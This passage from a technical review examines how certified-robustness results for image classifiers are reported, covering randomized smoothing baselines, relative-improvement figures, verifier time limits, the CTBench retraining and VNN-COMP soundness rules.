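| 0.5 | 81 | 77 | 4 | 5.2% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 57 | 23 | 40.4% |
| 1.0 | 77 | 53 | 24 | 45.3% |
| 1.25 | 75 | 41 | 34 | 82.9% |
| 1.5 | 73 | 36 | 37 | 102.8% |
| 1.75 | 70 | 32 | 38 | 118.8% |
| 2.0 | 68 | 27 | 41 | 151.9% |
| 2.25 | 65 | 23 | 42 | 182.6% |

A lead of 42 points is very large in this field, and it would be just as clear to say that UCAN certifies 2.8 times as many images as the best baseline. But the percentage makes the lead seem to grow much faster than it does. Between radius 1.25 and 2.25, the lead grows from 34 points to 42, while the relative improvement more than doubles. The decimal place in the percentage is also meaningless, because both scores are rounded to whole percentages, and that rounding alone allows any relative improvement from about 174% to 191%.

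On ImageNet, the relative improvement ranges from −8.6% to +121.1%, depending on the radius and on whether Hong and colleagues measure the certified region by its worst direction or by its volume.

| Radius | Best baseline in the table | UCAN by radius | UCAN by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 65 (−4.4%) | 71 (+4.4%) |
| 0.5 | 66 | 62 (−6.1%) | 66 (0.0%) |
| 1.0 | 62 | 58 (−6.5%) | 62 (0.0%) |
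| 1.5 | 58 | 53 (−8.6%) | 58 (0.0%) |
| 2.0 | 44 | 50 (+13.6%) | 54 (+22.7%) |
| 2.5 | 37 | 46 (+24.3%) | 51 (+37.8%) |
| 3.0 | 32 | 43 (+34.4%) | 47 (+46.9%) |
| 3.5 | 19 | 38 (+100.0%) | 42 (+121.1%) |

Hong and colleagues report every percentage, including the negative ones, under a clear label. They also acknowledge that UCAN is behind at some small radii on MNIST and ImageNet, which they attribute to a less well-trained classifier.

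The abstract leaves out the two scores used to calculate the 182.6% improvement and the fact that it applies only to CIFAR-10. The results section gives improvements of 142.5% on MNIST, 182.6% on CIFAR-10 and 121.1% on ImageNet, all from the last column of a table. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are by radius, but the ImageNet figure is by volume, which gives a higher improvement on that dataset.

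Whichever baseline is used, the certificates may also not apply to a deployed classifier, because these results come from the version of UCAN that sets the noise separately for each clean image.

### Baselines that don't match the table

The CIFAR-10 improvements of 5.2% at radius 0.5 and 45.3% at radius 1.0 imply baselines of 77% and 53%. The highest baselines printed in those columns are 67% and 45%, which would give improvements of 21% and 71%.

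The missing numbers are in the ANCER paper, where Eiras and colleagues tested the method on networks trained in three ways. With Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian training, it certifies 77% at radius 0.5 and 53% at 1.0. With MACER training, it certifies 67% and 34%. Hong and colleagues evidently calculated the two percentages from the Gaussian-trained network but printed the row for the MACER-trained one.

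This mismatch makes UCAN's printed gains smaller than its own table implies, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to inflate them. But UCAN doesn't use the stronger ANCER row consistently. That row has 86% at radius 0 and 85% at radius 0.25, which would put UCAN 1.2% and 2.4% behind, instead of level and 2.5% ahead.

Gaps in the ANCER row have a larger effect. Eiras and colleagues list no CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.75, and UCAN's improvement jumps there from 5.2% to 40.4%. UCAN's own score barely changes, from 81% to 80%, but the baseline drops from 77% to 57% because there is no ANCER result to compare against. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, so ANCER's true score at 0.75 must lie between 53% and 77%. UCAN's improvement is therefore between 4% and 40%.

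The same thing happens in the last column for ImageNet. ANCER is the strongest baseline from radius 0.5 to 3.0, the largest radius for which it has published results, and it still certifies 32% there. At 3.5 the best baseline falls to 19%, and the improvement by volume jumps from 46.9% to 121.1%. The headline ImageNet figure therefore comes from the one large radius at which ANCER has no published result. If ANCER certified as much as 32% at 3.5, the improvement would be 31%, so the true value could be anywhere between 31% and 121%.

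In their related-work section, Hong and colleagues compare UCAN's 75% at radius 1.25 with 31% for ANCER. In the ANCER paper, Eiras and colleagues report that 31% at radius 1.5 and give no figure for 1.25, where ANCER's score could be anywhere from 31% to 53%.

The rows for Cohen and colleagues' method also contain an error. They are identical on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (83%, 61%, 43% and so on, down to 4% at radius 2.25), even though MNIST is a much easier dataset. Hong and Hong print the same numbers for CIFAR-10 only, which suggests that someone copied the CIFAR-10 row into the MNIST table. Hedayatnia and colleagues list the method at 70.6% on MNIST at radius 1.0, where the UCAN table has 22%.

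The copied row is also inaccurate for CIFAR-10, where it repeats the mistaken 7% and 4% at radii 2.0 and 2.25 from Salman and colleagues' summary table. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran Cohen and colleagues' released networks on 500 images and got 9.8% and 7.6%. None of this changes UCAN's headline result, because other methods are the best baselines in those columns.

### Which work is "Denoise 1"?

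The best ImageNet baseline in the UCAN table has a certified accuracy of 66% at radius 0.5, yet Carlini and colleagues report 71.1%. The table cites their paper in a row called "Denoise 1", but lists a certified accuracy of 41% at the same radius.

The 41% comes from DiffSmooth, a method that extends Carlini and colleagues' approach. After the diffusion model has cleaned up a noisy picture, DiffSmooth makes several copies with a little fresh noise added to each, averages the classifier's confidence over them, and counts the result as one vote. One of Zhang and colleagues' baselines omits this step and pairs the diffusion model with ResNet-50 classifiers trained on noisy images. This baseline's results, rounded to whole percentages, match the "Denoise 1" row in every column on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

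So the row shows another group's variant of the cited method. The next table compares published ImageNet results, in percent, for combinations of a diffusion model and a classifier. All use 10,000 samples per image.

| Tested by | Classifier | Test images | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT large, ordinary training | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
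| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, ordinary training | 100 | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, fine-tuned on denoised images | 100 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 500 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50, trained on noisy images ("Denoise 1") | 500 | 40.6 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 13.4 |

At radius 0.5, essentially the same method scores from 41% to 71%, and the UCAN table has the lowest figure. The range is this wide mainly because BEiT large is a much bigger network than ResNet-50 and was trained on more data.

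A fair argument for leaving out the BEiT results is that UCAN uses a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and comparing networks of the same size shows the effect of the smoothing method more clearly. But the table then needs a note that it covers only ResNets, and the row needs to name the group that produced the result, because a reader who looks up the citation will find 71.1%.

DiffSmooth is listed as "Denoise 2", again with ResNet-50 results. With BEiT large, DiffSmooth certifies 77.2% at radius 0.5. Measured by radius, UCAN is 19.7% behind that baseline, not 6.1%.

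Even when the comparison is restricted to ResNet-50, the printed percentages aren't fully reliable. For ImageNet, Hong and colleagues copied ANCER's results on a network trained with SmoothAdv. On the Gaussian-trained ResNet-50, ANCER certifies 70% at radius 0.5 and 61% at 1.5. Against those results, UCAN's ties by volume at the same radii become deficits of 5.7% and 4.9%.

### What comes along with a copied number

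A copied baseline brings its original test conditions with it, and these can favor either side.

- **Sample count.** UCAN's ImageNet results use 100,000 samples per image and DiffSmooth's use 10,000. That limits DiffSmooth to a radius of 3.20 at σ = 1.0, so it could only have scored zero at 3.5. The UCAN table has a dash there.
- **Test images.** Hong and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while Zhang and colleagues certified 500, which adds a sampling error of several points to each DiffSmooth entry.
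- **Network.** Eiras and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, not the ResNet-110 of most smoothing papers. With Gaussian training and no ANCER, they measured 71% at radius 0.25 and 51% at 0.5. The copied Cohen row has 61% and 43%.
- **Training data.** The SmoothAdv and DiffSmooth rows for CIFAR-10 are from models trained with extra data. UCAN used none, so here the comparison is harder on UCAN.

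Rerunning the baselines removes most of these differences. Zhang and colleagues reran two of their ImageNet baselines, using released networks and the same 10,000 samples as for their own method, but copied the results for several others. Eiras and colleagues compared ANCER with uniform noise on the same trained networks, so the network and its training can't explain the gains.

### A demanding standard, if the rivals are measured alike

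Comparing a method with the best baseline at each radius is stricter than comparing it with a single chosen baseline. In the CIFAR-10 table, the best baseline is DiffSmooth at radius 0.75, ANCER at 1.0, and, from 1.25 onward, a method that searches for a good σ for each image. UCAN is therefore compared with a combination of results that no single earlier method achieves.

Luck also works against the newcomer, because the highest of many scores tends to be too high. With 15 equally good rivals on CIFAR-10, the bias would be about 0.7 points. (The authors of the new method may win this back by picking the best of their own settings.)

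These advantages depend on a complete list of competing methods, all tested under the same conditions. Leaving out one strong result can turn a deficit into a gain, however many weak baselines the table includes. This applies to both relative gains and gains in percentage points, but a missing result distorts relative gains most at large radii, where scores are low and authors tend to find their headline figures.

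### The same gains in both units

Besides their 14-point lead at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues report a 30-point gain over the best earlier method that also puts a denoiser in front of a classifier, which is a relative gain of 73%. The table converts the 14-point lead and other gains that authors highlight to relative terms.

| Paper | Dataset and radius | From | To | Gain in points | Relative improvement |
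|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | MNIST, 1.25 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 2.2 | 2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 3.8 | 9% |
| Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet, 0.5 | 57.0 | 71.1 | 14.1 | 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, 1.5 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 47% |
| Hong and Hong | CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 16 | 45 | 29 | 181% |
| Hong and colleagues (UCAN) | CIFAR-10, 2.25 | 23 | 65 | 42 | 183% |

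The last two rows show how much the unit matters. Hong and Hong report an improvement of 29%, meaning percentage points. Three years later, the UCAN paper reports a relative improvement of 182.6%. The two gains are almost the same in relative terms, but a reader who compares only the reported figures would think the gain had grown sixfold.

A gain written with a percent sign can be either a difference in percentage points or a relative improvement. Hedayatnia and colleagues state their MNIST gain in percentage points but write their CIFAR-10 gains as 2.7% and 3.8%, which are also percentage points. As relative improvements, the CIFAR-10 gains would be 5.2% and 8.9%. Only smaller gains can be confused in this way, because a figure of 182.6% can't be a difference between two accuracies.

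Reporting gains in percentage points doesn't protect against a weak or incomplete set of baselines either. Hedayatnia and colleagues report a 2.7-point gain at radius 0.75 over a baseline of 51.9%. They leave out an ensemble method listed at 52.4% in Carlini and colleagues' table, which would reduce the gain to 2.2 points. On MNIST, the 2.2-point gain that Hedayatnia and colleagues report amounts to 11 of 500 images and comes from the best of four versions of their method. The other three score between 90.2% and 91.0%.

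Zhang and colleagues give both scores in their abstract, 36.0% for the best baseline and 53.0% for their method, which makes the claim easy to check. Their ImageNet table has no baseline of 36.0% at radius 1.5. The highest baseline is 38.4%, so the gain should be 14.6 points, not 17.0.

Papers seem to rarely report relative improvements in certified accuracy. Eiras and colleagues report them for ACR, where ANCER improves on the best uniform noise for each image by 13% to 47%. Relative improvements are less risky there because the baselines, between 1.0 and 1.4, are well above zero. For certified accuracy at radius 0.5, Eiras and colleagues give the old and new scores instead.

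Hong and Hong also compare methods by fixing the certified accuracy and measuring the gain in radius. At a certified accuracy of 20%, their method reaches a radius of 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and 3.73 on ImageNet, compared with 1.10 and 1.92 for Cohen and colleagues' method. This avoids dividing by a score close to zero, but the result still depends on the chosen accuracy.

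## Certificates without sampling

A neural network verifier tries to prove robustness for each test image without adding noise or taking a vote. It does this at one fixed perturbation size, usually ℓ∞ 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The result is one percentage instead of a curve, because every other size would need new proofs. Researchers tend to train a separate network for each size, so the 2/255 and 8/255 entries in one row of a results table usually come from different networks.

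### How a verifier builds a proof

At ℓ∞ 2/255, each input value can lie up to 2/255 above or below its original value. The verifier works out what the network could return for any such input.

1. It carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, which gives a range for every class score. This is bound propagation.
2. If the correct class stays ahead of every other class even in the worst case, the proof is complete.
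3. If not, the verifier splits the problem into two cases and computes new, narrower ranges for each.
4. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time. This is branch and bound.

The simplest kind of bound propagation is interval bound propagation (IBP). For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b, ranges with midpoints μ and half-widths r become

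$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is W without its minus signs. This is fast but pessimistic, because it lets every value be at its worst at the same time.

Splitting corrects for that. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds allow a lead as low as −0.5 and the proof fails. But the two outputs are never both positive. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, one output is zero in each half, so the lead is at least 0.5 in both and the proof succeeds.

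A complete verifier can settle every image this way with enough time. But each split can double the number of cases, so the time grows exponentially in the worst case.

### When the proof doesn't finish

An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, even if the network is robust on that image. A published certified accuracy therefore depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit.

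*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) ran three verifiers of increasing strength on the same CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ 2/255. Each row below gives the results for one training method. IBP training optimizes interval bounds over the whole perturbation range, SABR optimizes them only in a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP mixes interval bounds with training on adversarial examples. All figures are percentages of the test set.

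| Training method | Interval bounds | Tighter linear bounds | Branch and bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The same MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 0.62%, 23.31% or 64.41% depending on the verifier, and the ranking of the three methods reverses between the first column and the third. Even with the strongest verifier, certified accuracy is 3.3 points below accuracy under attack for MTL-IBP, compared with 0.1 for IBP, so more computing time could raise MTL-IBP's certified accuracy more than IBP's.

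The effect is most extreme for networks trained only on adversarial examples. One of them has 72.41% accuracy under attack, but Mao and colleagues list its certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish that the rate is near zero, since a verifier that could certify about 26% of all images in that time would still fail on all ten about one time in twenty.

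Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report timeouts for newer MTL-IBP networks. With 1,000 seconds per image at 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of images for a standard network and timed out on another 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. With unlimited time, the standard network would score between 66.0% and 72.6% and the wider one between 60.3% and 74.6%, so either could be more robust.

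The competition used 60 tasks from these networks and four similar ones, deliberately including many hard images. In a preliminary run with the 1,000-second limit, α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of the 60, by a proof or an adversarial example. In the competition, where the limit averaged six minutes, it settled 38. It proved robustness in 27 of them, while the next three tools proved 22, 16 and 6. (The selection works against α,β-CROWN, because 30% of the tasks are ones it had failed to finish in the preliminary run, compared with 5% of all the images tested.)

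Strong verifiers differ much less on a full test set. Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 15 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255 had a proof from one verifier but not the other.

### Retraining six methods in one library

Researchers who propose new training methods often copy baseline results from earlier papers that used other verifiers, time limits and training schedules. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove these differences. They implemented six certified training methods in one library, trained the same seven-layer network with each, and certified the resulting networks using MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also tuned the settings of every method, including the old ones, and corrected how earlier code handled batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside the network.

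Certified accuracy was higher in the retrained results than in the published ones in 26 of 30 comparisons. The table gives both in percent for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
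| SABR | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
| TAPS | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
| STAPS | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

Tuning seems to matter more than the corrected code. Mao and colleagues could separate the two effects in only one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The corrected code with the old settings raised certified accuracy from 93.10% to 93.18%, and tuning then raised it to 93.80%.

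The share of the claimed progress that remained depends on the perturbation size. The next table gives the best method's lead over IBP in percentage points.

| Setting | Lead in published figures | Lead after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

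Mao and colleagues write in their abstract that the claimed advantage of recent methods "drops significantly". This is true at the larger perturbation sizes, where the lead was already small and less than a third of it remains. But about four fifths of the lead remains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and nearly all of it remains on TinyImageNet.

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's remaining lead over IBP in certified accuracy is within the variation between training runs. Over three seeds, IBP averages 34.99% with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and MTL-IBP averages 35.23% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. But MTL-IBP, the newer method, has a clear advantage in clean accuracy, 54.28% against 48.51%.

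The published figures are the best of three seeds, while CTBench uses one fixed seed, so the comparison understates the improvement from retraining. But Mao and colleagues tuned on the same images they report results for, which overstates it. Some of the gain at 2/255 also came from trading away clean accuracy, which fell for five of the six methods.

Certified accuracy varies little between seeds in the repeated runs. Its standard deviation is at most 0.7 points in every setting, far below the 20 to 29 points that Le and Cao found for MNIST networks with ordinary training.

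### The figures in 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, a method built on the CTBench library. A teacher network is first trained on adversarial examples, which makes it robust but hard to verify. A second network then learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean images, and an IBP term in its training keeps this second network verifiable.

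The table compares their results with those of two other methods, with clean accuracy in parentheses. CC-DIST also trains with a robust teacher, but it matches the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities.

| Method and source of the result | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | 64.41 (78.82) | 35.41 (54.28) | 27.73 (35.97) |
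| MTL-IBP, Ladner and colleagues | 66.04 (83.54) | 35.49 (57.19) | 27.81 (41.21) |
| CC-DIST, as published | 64.60 (81.55) | 35.52 (55.13) | 27.88 (43.78) |
| CC-DIST, retrained by Melis and colleagues | 59.80 (81.04) | 34.55 (54.32) | 23.57 (43.79) |
| AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 65.08 (79.21) | 35.84 (53.69) | 28.19 (40.06) |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, but at 2/255 the competition's MTL-IBP network beats it on both measures. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 63.24% in the original paper to 64.41% and then 66.04%. This 2.8-point rise is larger than the gap between any two methods in the table, apart from the retrained CC-DIST.

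That exception shows that a shared library isn't enough for a fair comparison. In their abstract, Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT improves on a feature-based method, CC-DIST, by up to 5.40 points "in a unified setup". They trained CC-DIST with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it scored 4.8 points below its published result. AD-CERT beats that published result by only about half a point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and another teacher could narrow the gap.

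Most baselines in their main table come from CTBench, which used MN-BaB for the proofs. They used α,β-CROWN instead, with limits of 400 seconds for branch and bound and 1,000 seconds in total. They usually ran the verifier on a slice of an A100 graphics processor, but for some of the harder settings they used a full A100 or the faster H100, which can do more work within a given time limit.

The paper also lists two certified accuracies for AD-CERT at 2/255, 65.08% and 65.20%, with the same clean accuracy of 79.21%. Both probably come from certifying one network twice, in which case 12 images changed status between the runs. That difference is small, but AD-CERT leads the published CC-DIST result by only 48 images.

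Across three training seeds at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%, but the MTL-IBP runs had a standard deviation of 0.90 points, so the results don't establish which method is better.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Some networks need no verifier because their design limits how fast the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of class scores by more than Ld. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, the ℓ2 certified radius is at least

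$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the radius is 0.424. One run of the network gives both the class and the radius, so these networks produce a whole certified accuracy curve with very little computation.

Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks commonly report ℓ2 certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The largest is below the 0.5 that smoothing papers often use for their headline result. The image with a radius of 0.424 would count toward certified accuracy at all three Lipschitz radii but not at 0.5.

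The same idea works in other norms. SortNet, a design from 2022, limits the change in the ℓ∞ norm. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, against 35.84% for AD-CERT. At 2/255 it certifies 56.94%, against 65.08% for AD-CERT. SortNet's four-year-old result is the highest in their table at 8/255, but Melis and colleagues restrict their claim of the best result to ReLU networks.

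### Deterministic and smoothing results in one table

Deterministic certificates are proofs, while smoothing certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. This difference hardly affects comparisons of the reported percentages, because false smoothing certificates are rare.

The difference in computation matters more to a user, because a verified network classifies an image in one run while a smoothed classifier may need thousands. Certification takes a lot of computation for both. AD-CERT's certification at 2/255 took about three days, or 26 seconds per test image on average.

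Which method has the higher certified accuracy can depend on the norm. Mao and colleagues compare their networks with adaptive randomized smoothing, a smoothing method from 2024, in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10. The smoothing method reaches at most 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, against 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP. But Gaussian noise protects against ℓ2 perturbations, and much of that protection is lost in the conversion to ℓ∞. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is just as loose, so smoothing would score higher in the ℓ2 norm.

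(The comparison also lists exactly 48.79% at 2/255 for both σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25. One of the two is probably a copying error, since at σ = 0.12 an image would need almost every vote to qualify.)

Cohen and colleagues handled these problems better when they compared smoothing with the deterministic certificates of Wong and colleagues (2018). They used the ℓ2 norm for both, matched the pixel scale of Wong and colleagues' released network, and plotted full curves instead of single radii. They also smoothed two networks, a small one of the same design and a much larger one. The large smoothed network did better than Wong and colleagues' network at every radius, and the small one did better at all but the smallest radii. The result for the small network is more informative because network size can't explain it. The smoothed classifiers still needed far more computation per prediction, which plots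 of accuracy against radius don't show.

### Rounding errors in verifiers

A deterministic certificate is a proof only if the verifier's arithmetic is sound, and rounding can cause errors in verifiers just as it can in smoothing code.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the rules of the yearly competition for verifiers. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports an adversarial example has to produce it. Each team picks one of three machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor. According to Le and Cao, the 2025 competition showed that rounding can make the same verification give different results on different hardware. They also cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues (2025), designed to expose such errors, on which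 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

Earlier competitions accepted adversarial examples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove robustness while another produced an accepted counterexample, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must stay exactly within the limits. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

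In the main 2026 results, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58. These incorrect results include missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so they don't give the number of false proofs. Some "robust" verdicts were not proofs. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimization, and its developer says its "robust" verdicts are unsound.

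In the competition, a false proof is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample. One set of tasks, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, therefore includes hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. The organizers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof of robustness. A paper that reports certified accuracy usually relies on a single verifier, without a second tool whose results could contradict it.
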